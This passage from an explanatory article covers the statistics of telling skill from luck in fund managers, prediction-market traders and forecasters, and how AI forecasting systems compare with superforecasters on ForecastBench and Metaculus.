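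This is a simplified version of a 2004 model by Jonathan Berk and Richard Green. Barras and colleagues found results that fit the model. Among the funds that attracted the most new money, 18% were skilled in the five years up to the inflow, but only 2.4% were in the following five years. Some of that fall could be regression to the mean, because investors also chase lucky funds, although the method is meant to exclude lucky funds from both figures.

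Fama and French say their results reject most of the model's predictions about returns. If investors moved their money as sensibly as the model assumes, the average alpha after costs would be zero, but investors lose nearly 1% a year. The model also doesn't easily explain the 24% of funds that Barras and colleagues class as unskilled. Money flows may explain why good funds stop beating the market, but not why people stay in bad ones.

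One way around the problem is to measure skill by the dollar value a manager adds, which in the example stays at $10 million as the fund grows. Using this measure, Berk and van Binsbergen (2012) found in *Measuring Managerial Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* that skill persisted for as long as ten years.

Skill can also be hard to detect when rivals are about equally able. If luck moves yearly returns by 5 points and true alphas have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, records take four years to reach a reliability of one half. If weaker managers improve or leave and the standard deviation falls to 1.25 points, it takes 16 years, and at 0.5 points it takes 100. In that last case, luck determines nearly all of the yearly rankings, even though every manager may be better than those of a generation ago.

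### Prediction-market traders

Prediction markets offer far more bets per person than fund management does. On Polymarket, the largest, a contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 20 cents implies a probability of about 20%. Most contracts settle with a clear yes or no, and anyone can download the complete trading history from a public blockchain.

In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) studied 588 million Polymarket trades and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. That alone is weak evidence of skill, because even in a game of chance, a few accounts that bet far more than everyone else would take most of the winnings. Performance persisted modestly from month to month, but the researchers caution that this may result from which traders stay in the sample.

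Successful traders in the researchers' data tend to post offers and wait for others to accept them. The biggest losers do too, according to *Predictably Unprofitable* (Investments & Wealth Review, 2026), a summary of a discussion with three of the researchers. Someone who studied only the winners might have mistaken this habit for the reason they succeeded.

#### Flipping the bets

Gomez-Cram and colleagues (2026) tested 1.72 million Polymarket accounts for skill. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes their method. For each account, the researchers kept the events, prices, amounts and times of all trades but chose at random whether the trader had bought or sold. They made one random choice per event, so that related bets flipped together, and repeated the process 10,000 times. An account counted as a skilled winner if its real profit was higher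 than the profit in at least 95% of the random versions.

Reversing every trade in an event turns a profit into an equal loss, so a small case is easy to check by hand. Suppose a trader made $10, $8, $6 and $4 on four events and lost $2 on a fifth, for a total of $26. Of the 32 ways to choose the signs of these five results, only two give a total of $26 or more. The p-value is 2/32, or 6.3%, so the trader narrowly fails. A trader needs at least five events to pass, because even four wins out of four have a p-value of 1/16, also 6.3%.

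The researchers classed 3.14% of accounts as skilled winners. In the City AM article *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gomez-Cram describes them as the roughly 3% who "earn profits persistently". The percentage doesn't establish that these accounts profit persistently, because luck alone could let up to 5% of accounts pass the test.

Fresh data provide much better evidence. When the researchers selected skilled accounts using one set of events and tested them on another, 44% passed again. If no more than 5% of unskilled accounts can pass the second test, at least 41% of the selected accounts must have had a real edge. But the researchers chose the second set of events at random, so both sets cover the same period. A trader whose approach happened to suit those years could pass both tests and then fail in later years.

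Ranking traders by profit is a poor way to find the skilled ones. The Jerusalem Post reports that only 12% of Polymarket's biggest winners by profit did better than their random benchmark, and that about 60% of the accounts whose profits were attributed to luck lost money on a second set of events. It also reports that only about 10% of mutual funds classed as skilled kept that status in a parallel test.

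The test doesn't show where an edge comes from. A sports fan who reads injury news quickly and an official trading on secrets may both pass. It also doesn't measure skill at choosing which events to bet on, since it keeps those choices fixed. And it misses anyone who makes one well-informed bet and leaves. It classified three accounts as merely lucky that had bet on the removal of Venezuela's president shortly before the American operation in January 2026. One account's profit matches the roughly $410,000 that US prosecutors say a soldier made with classified information.

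Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* covers a study by Della Vedova that separates picking the right side from getting a good price. Across 222 million trades, getting a good price mattered more for profit. Randomly flipping a trader's bets doesn't separate the two, because a trader who regularly pays slightly less than a bet is worth will also do better than the flipped versions.

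#### Whether and when

Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) used a similar test in *Whether Is Not When* on bets about geopolitical events. Polymarket often lists the same question about these events with several deadlines. They split each profit into a part for predicting whether the event would happen and a part for predicting when.

A week before the United States struck Iran on February 28, 2026, a contract for a strike by that date cost 20 cents, and one for a strike by the end of the year cost 75 cents. These prices implied a 75% chance of a strike that year and, if one came, a 27% chance (0.20/0.75) that it would come by February 28. A buyer of the 20-cent contract made 80 cents. Under the formula, 7 cents of this came from knowing that a strike would come (0.27 × 0.25) and 73 cents from knowing when.

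| Accounts that bet on at least five questions | Whether | When |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts tested | 71,133 | 13,241 |
| Significant at the 5% level | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| Estimated share with real skill | 0.0% | 1.4–3.8% |

In the "whether" column, 5.0% of accounts passed, as expected from luck alone. More than 3,500 accounts therefore had a significant record, but nothing indicates that any of them was skilled. For timing, the excess over 5% suggests that a few traders had an edge. The estimated share rises to between 7.0% and 10.7% among accounts that bet on at least ten questions.

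Fan and colleagues then selected accounts using the earlier half of the questions and tested them on the later half, a stricter check than a random split. For timing, 22.5% of the selected accounts were significant in the later half, compared with 9.0% of the others.

#### Bets that win or lose together

The 9.0% is higher than the 5% expected from luck. Some of those accounts may be skilled, but the excess may also arise because the questions are linked. The 338 sets of deadlines belong to only 45 storylines, such as the confrontation between the United States and Iran, so a trader could win on a dozen questions by guessing right about one storyline.

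When many traders bet on the same event, a single outcome can make luck look like skill, as it did in the 2024 US presidential election. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compares traders by where they live. In areas where less than 40% of voters chose the Republicans, 33.7% of traders made a profit, compared with 50.6% in areas where more than 60% did. Profits followed the local swing toward Trump since 2020, not how Republican an area had long been. This suggests that traders in Republican areas did better because they had bought more Trump contracts in a year when Trump won, rather than because they were better forecasters.

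In simulations for *Beyond Profit Rankings*, Jia and Sun (2026) found that when they treated linked events as independent, between 12.5% and 39.4% of their discoveries were false, even after a correction for multiple tests. When they modelled the links correctly, the rate was 0.4% to 0.6%. With real traders, nobody knows exactly which events are linked or how strongly, so the true error rate probably lies between these results.

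They also followed 1,101 real accounts selected for good past results. The odds of making a profit were 2.63 times as high after a profitable week as after an unprofitable one. Much of this difference came from accounts with no profit or loss in the earlier week. The statistical model ranked a future winner above a future loser 68% of the time with those weeks included, but only 58% without them.

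Jia and Sun then copied some of these accounts' trades with real money, about $1 at a time, and lost $3.04 on 20 purchases. A simulated version with 283 purchases gained about $44, but one trade made $56 and the other 282 lost money overall. Neither result is strong evidence about the copied traders' skill, since a follower often pays a higher price than the original trader and 20 small bets are far too few to detect an edge.

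## Forecasters and how many questions they need

A trader's profit depends on prices and bet sizes as well as predictions. Forecasters who just state probabilities avoid both complications, but they have much shorter records than poker players. A forecasting tournament may have only 100 questions, and a question about a war or an election can take months to settle.

Questions also vary a lot in difficulty, and many platforms let people choose which ones to answer, so someone can look skilled by answering easy ones. Outcomes are also less independent than poker hands, which each start with a fresh shuffle, because a single recession can determine the answers to dozens of economic questions.

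### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question. (Some tournaments use a version that is twice as large.)

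If an event's true probability is p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) attributes the first part to "irreducible randomness", which affects even a perfect forecaster. The second part is the square of the forecaster's error, so forecasters get the best expected score by saying what they believe.

The first part makes it hard to compare scores on different questions. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, imagines one place where it rains on half of all days and another where it rains on one day in ten. A forecaster who always gives the local average as the chance of rain will score about 0.25 in the first place and 0.09 in the second, despite knowing no more about the weather in the second place than in the first.

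If only the winner gets a prize, honest forecasting also stops being the best strategy, and the results partly reflect how people take risks. MacKay was leading a football prediction tournament at York University's mathematics department with a few matches to go, and switched to more cautious forecasts to protect the lead. The new forecasts turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers' odds, which the runner-up had been using all along. People in second or third place have an incentive to exaggerate their forecasts instead, because this gives them a better chance of a lucky win.

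### How many questions separate two forecasters

Suppose forecaster A always states the true probability p, and forecaster B is always too high by d. If X is the outcome (1 or 0), B's score on one question minus A's is

(p + d − X)² − (p − X)² = d² + 2d(p − X)

The average value of X is p, so the expected difference is d². The standard deviation of X is √(p(1 − p)), so the standard deviation of the difference is 2d × √(p(1 − p)).

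With p = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the expected difference is 0.01 per question and the standard deviation is 0.1. After n questions, A's expected lead is 0.01 × n and the typical swing from luck is 0.1 × √n. The two are equal at 100 questions. In general,

n = c × 4p(1 − p) / d²

where c is 1 for this break-even point and 7.85 for a test at the 5% level with 80% power, as in poker.

| True probability | B's error | Questions until the expected lead equals the swing from luck | Questions for 80% power |
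|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 points | 400 | 3,140 |
| 50% | 10 points | 100 | 785 |
| 50% | 20 points | 25 | 196 |
| 10% | 10 points | 36 | 283 |

MacKay calculates that a forecaster whose probabilities are off by 10 percentage points beats a perfect forecaster 16% of the time over 100 questions and 2% of the time over 400.

All real forecasters make errors, and the amount of luck in a contest between them depends on how far apart their forecasts are. Aldous simulated tournaments of 100 questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%. A forecaster who was typically off by 10 percentage points beat one who was typically off by 15 points 78% of the time. If their errors were in random directions, a test would need about 1,100 such questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

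Winning against a large field is even weaker evidence of skill. When Aldous simulated 300 contestants with errors ranging from 0 to 30 points, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the very best never won. The best forecasters give nearly the same forecasts, so they get nearly the same score. Those with errors of around 10 points do worse on average, but their forecasts differ more, and a few happen to err toward the actual outcome on most questions.

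When the errors ranged from 15 to 45 points, the better forecasters did win more often. The model also assumes that contestants' errors are independent, but real contestants read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, which makes a lucky outlier less likely.

Nobody knows the true probabilities in practice, so people often check a forecaster's calibration, meaning whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Checking calibration also takes many questions. With 50 forecasts of 70%, the share that come true has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, and lowering it to 2.5 takes 336 forecasts. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing much, for example by giving the local average chance of rain every day, which doesn't help distinguish wet days from dry ones.

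### When one cause decides many questions

These numbers assume independent questions. If the score differences on any two questions have a correlation of r, the variance of their average over n questions is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be with independent questions. The effective number of questions is therefore

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation r | 100 questions count as | 1,000 questions count as | Upper limit |
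|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |

With a correlation of just 0.05, no number of questions can provide as much information as 20 independent ones. It would therefore be impossible to match even the 25 independent questions that the earlier table lists for a forecaster who is off by 20 points.

Correlated outcomes cause this problem only if the forecaster's errors also tend to be in the same direction. A forecaster who overestimates the Democrats' chances in every state will look good or bad in all of them together, but much of the shared luck cancels if the estimates are too high in half of the states and too low in the rest.

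Good Judgment sells forecasts by people it calls superforecasters, chosen for their past accuracy. Its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares their forecasts for 16 US Senate races, a small set of linked questions, with Polymarket's prices on the day before the election. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, assuming a Democratic win in Alaska, where counting was still under way.

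About two-fifths of that lead came from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52% chance and Polymarket gave 43%. The Democrat won, but a loss would have cut the overall lead from 0.015 to about 0.004. The superforecasters also gave the winning Democrats in Ohio and Michigan higher chances than Polymarket did. A modest national swing could have produced all three wins, so the 16 races provide much less evidence than 16 independent questions would.

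Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions about AI with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Todd predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

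A single misjudgment explains many of the misses, even though the questions cover mathematics, programming and business. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, and Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who guessed right about the trend would have done well on most of the questions, and that one good guess could have been luck. The questions aren't completely linked, since most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by then. But a hundred questions about AI benchmarks may provide only as much evidence about who forecasts well as a few independent questions would.

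### Whether superforecasters stay on top

The best-known evidence of lasting skill comes from the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. The project recruited thousands of volunteers and beat four other teams in a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Most of the questions were about geopolitical events between a month and a year away.

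After each year, the project named roughly the top 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters" and put them in elite teams. Aldous quotes Mellers and colleagues' 2015 finding that superforecasters stayed highly accurate, "defying expectations of regression toward the mean 2 years in a row". Regression was expected because some of their earlier success must have been luck.

*Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015) reports a correlation of about 0.65 between forecasters' results in consecutive years, compared with only around 0.1 between two half-years in the online poker data. If each year's forecasting record covered 100 questions and skill never changed, about 54 questions would be enough for a reliability of one half.

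The book also says that about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2% the following year. If results are normally distributed with a year-to-year correlation of 0.65, only about 27% should stay, and the group should lose about a third of its lead.

The most likely reason for the gap is that the project changed the superforecasters' working conditions when it promoted them. They had able, motivated team-mates to share information with and a title to live up to. According to Tetlock and Gardner, people who joined an elite team became about 50% more accurate. Selecting people for their good results can't explain an improvement, since they should be less lucky the second time and so look worse.

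Forecasters' accuracy also depends on the conditions they work in. The project randomly assigned ordinary volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without training. Tetlock and Gardner report that about an hour of training improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and that teams were 23% more accurate than people working alone. Effort probably matters too, because someone who updates forecasts every week will beat an equally able person who forgets about them.

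Training, teamwork and effort all count as skill in the broad sense. Confounding them with individual ability matters when hiring a single superforecaster, who may lose part of the advantage without the team. A cleaner test would promote only a random half of the top forecasters and leave the rest in their old conditions. Aldous doubts that a high place in one tournament is as strong a sign of ability as the selection assumed. If he is right, the superforecasters' continued success is even better evidence for training and teamwork.

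### Comparing people who answered different questions

The most effective remedy is to give everyone the same questions, as in duplicate card play, because the luck of each event then affects everyone's score and partly cancels. Suppose one forecaster is perfect and another is off by 10 percentage points in random directions, with the mix of probabilities that Aldous used. The expected difference between their scores equals the swing from luck after about 67 shared questions, compared with about 860 questions each if they answer separate random sets.

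The drawback is that people must spend time on subjects they know nothing about, and many won't answer everything. A tournament then has to exclude those people or fill in their missing forecasts. ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of AI systems and people, requires AI systems to answer 95% of the questions and counts any missing forecast as 50%.

Another option is to score each forecast relative to other people's forecasts on the same question. This avoids penalizing forecasters for attempting hard questions. But the same forecasts will earn fewer points against a stronger field, just as a poker player's win rate falls against better opponents.

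A tournament can also estimate how hard each question was and subtract that from the score. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, introduced such an adjustment to ForecastBench in 2025. For questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms, the main leaderboard now measures difficulty by the Brier score of the market price.

Suppose one forecaster has a Brier score of 0.06 on questions where the market scores 0.05, and another has 0.15 where the market scores 0.17. Lower scores are better, so the first has the better raw score. Subtracting the market's score gives +0.01 for the first and −0.02 for the second, so the second has the better adjusted score. In simulations by the Forecasting Research Institute, the non-profit that runs ForecastBench, rankings based on this adjustment had a correlation of 0.91 with the forecasters'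 true order, compared with 0.81 for scores relative to peers and 0.64 for plain Brier scores.

In *The Copier Line*, a detailed analysis of ForecastBench, Dominus (2026) found a weakness in the adjustment. Forecasters do better relative to the market when the price is near 50% than when it is near 0% or 100%. Across all entries, the difference was 0.035, twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. A forecaster whose questions happen to be priced nearer 50% can therefore get an undeserved advantage. Among the strongest entries the difference was only 0.013, and Dominus estimates that the superforecasters' mix of questions hardly affected their score.

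To account for linked outcomes, an analyst can group questions that share a cause and treat each group's average as a single result. The error margins become more accurate but much wider, because 200 questions may shrink to 15 groups. The analyst should choose the groups before seeing the results.

### AI systems against people

ForecastBench generates "dataset" questions automatically from sources such as share prices and economic statistics, and takes "market" questions from forecasting platforms. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

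A one-sided test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, so luck could easily explain the gap in accuracy. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

A high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally good, especially when one record is short. According to Dominus, the human results come from 39 superforecasters who each forecast once, in July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had an answer, and each type counts for half of the total score. The original set had only about 110 dataset questions, so most of the 521 seem to be the same questions scored at several dates, and therefore not independent of each other.

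Market questions are probably the better test of judgment, and Cassi's system was the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on them.

| Forecaster | Brier score relative to the market | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 |

These intervals imply that the gap of 0.0047 has a standard error of about 0.012, so the AI system could easily be 0.02 better or worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.0047, each record would need over 50 times as many questions, or roughly 3,000 for the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

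Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the test compares new AI systems with people who answered two years earlier, mostly alone and with little chance to update. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the experiments with teams support its point about working conditions. The test measures AI against superforecasters working in an unusual way, rather than against the best people can do. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

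A system can also score well without forecasting skill by copying a good market price. All the superforecasters and many of the AI systems could see a market price for each market question, and Good Judgment points out that one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

Dominus compared 527 entries with the price each was shown. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than that price and none was significantly better. Without the correction, the superforecasters (p = 0.017) and Cassi's system (p = 0.004) were both significantly better. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had already singled them out.

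That works for the superforecasters, who were always the human benchmark. It's less convincing for Cassi's system, because the system drew attention in July by doing well on the leaderboard, and the August test must have reused many of the same results.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a more current comparison, in which professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same new questions. *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* (2024) describes combining the best bots into one team, so that there is one comparison with the professionals instead of dozens. That year's first tournament had over 300 yes-or-no questions for the bots. The table shows the bot team's average score per question relative to the professionals, from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026).

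| Season | Bots relative to professionals | Significant lead for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The summer 2026 result has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the professionals' true lead could have been anywhere from about −6 to +6.5 points. That is precise enough to show that the bots have closed most of the large gap of 2025. However, a test this size has an 80% chance of detecting a lead only if the lead is at least about 9 points.

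Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so the choice of bots also matters a great deal.

In 2026, an AI won for the first time in a separate Metaculus contest open to both people and machines, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). One win in a large field is weak evidence of the winner's skill. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in late August. This is stronger evidence that AI systems forecast well, although how strong depends partly on how many of them entered.

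Some other tests are too small to add much evidence. Good Judgment describes one by the Financial Times in which an AI system did as well as the market at forecasting US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The central bank makes eight decisions a year, so the test covered only about 14, all of which depended on the same economy.

The review *AI forecasting in 2026* covers a system that scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters. If their forecasts typically differed by 10 percentage points on events with even odds, it would take about 8,700 questions to confirm a gap that small. Tests on past events also risk leakage, because a search may find an article written after the answer was known. A test of the same system on 64 live markets avoided that risk, but the system's developers said the test was too small to distinguish the system's performance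 from the market's.

### When judges give the scores

A forecast can be checked against an election result or a share price without relying on anyone's opinion. Musicians, figure skaters and writers depend on judges, who make consistent errors as well as random ones. A judge may score a pianist too low every time because they dislike the pianist's style, or be more lenient with someone famous.

Suppose a performer's scores vary by 1 point from one occasion to the next through chance. Each judge also has a fixed liking or dislike for the performer, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the performer's reputation moves all the judges together by 0.3 points. With J judges and n performances, the standard error of the performer's average score is

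√(0.3² + 0.5²/J + 1²/n)

if the same judges score every performance. Only the last term shrinks with repetition.

| Panel of five | 1 performance | 10 performances | 100 performances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same judges, names visible | 1.07 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| New judges each time, names visible | 1.07 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| New judges each time, names hidden | 1.02 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

With the same judges, the error can never fall below 0.37 points. Such scores may be very consistent from year to year, but part of that consistency comes from the judges keeping the same opinions. A high correlation between two seasons therefore doesn't prove lasting skill unless different judges scored them. Hiding names removes the effect of reputation, although a judge may still recognise someone's style.

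First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) uses several of these safeguards to grade AI systems on mathematical research problems. About 30 experts review the solutions double blind and give separate marks for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work, which makes it harder for elegant writing to hide a mistake in the proof.

However, good judging can't make up for a small number of problems. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) reported that one system had solved nine problems out of ten and another had solved seven. Even if the first solved all seven of those problems and two more, the p-value for the difference would be 0.5. Which problems suit which system could also depend on luck.

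### Rare and distant events

People often consult forecasters about wars, pandemics or technologies decades away, but forecasters' records come mostly from short-term questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions with known answers skew toward the shortest time spans. This is hard to avoid, because forecasts about 2050 can't be scored until then.

Scores on rare events are uninformative without many questions, even when the answers come quickly. Suppose 100 independent events each have a true probability of 1%. One forecaster says 1% every time and another says 0%. There is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the second forecaster gets the better score. A test with 80% power to tell them apart would need about 3,100 such questions, which would take 3,100 years with one question a year about a single once-in-a-century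 disaster.

Pooling many kinds of rare events gives quicker answers, but it requires assuming that someone who judges earthquakes well also judges coups well. Overall averages can hide differences in accuracy between subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

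Questions about the distant future may also call for different abilities. Following the news closely and knowing how often similar events have happened help in forecasting next month's election. Over 20 years, the outcome depends more on which trends continue and which new causes appear.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) regards AI systems as at least as good as top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but asks how far this success extends to other kinds. In a test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as what would happen to the stock market if a certain party won. Causal questions are even harder to score, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get around this with the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and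 compare the results. However, success in a game may not carry over to politics.

Forecasts of AI progress are the clearest case of a good forecasting record failing to carry over to another subject. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would that year solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September.

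One such miss would mean little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. In Todd's review, the people with the best record in geopolitics underestimated AI the most, which is more worrying. But those misses largely share one cause, so they are also weak evidence that superforecasters are generally bad at long-term questions.

An example shows how to discount a short-term record when estimating long-term skill. Suppose a forecaster is two standard deviations better than average on short-term questions, the record has a reliability of 0.65, and true skill on short-term and long-term questions has a correlation of 0.4. The best estimate of the forecaster's long-term skill is 2 × 0.65 × 0.4, or about 0.5 standard deviations above average. Thousands more short-term questions could raise the reliability almost to 1, but the same lead would still imply a long-term advantage of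 only 0.8 standard deviations. Nobody knows the value of that correlation, and estimating it would take many long-term forecasts whose outcomes are already known.
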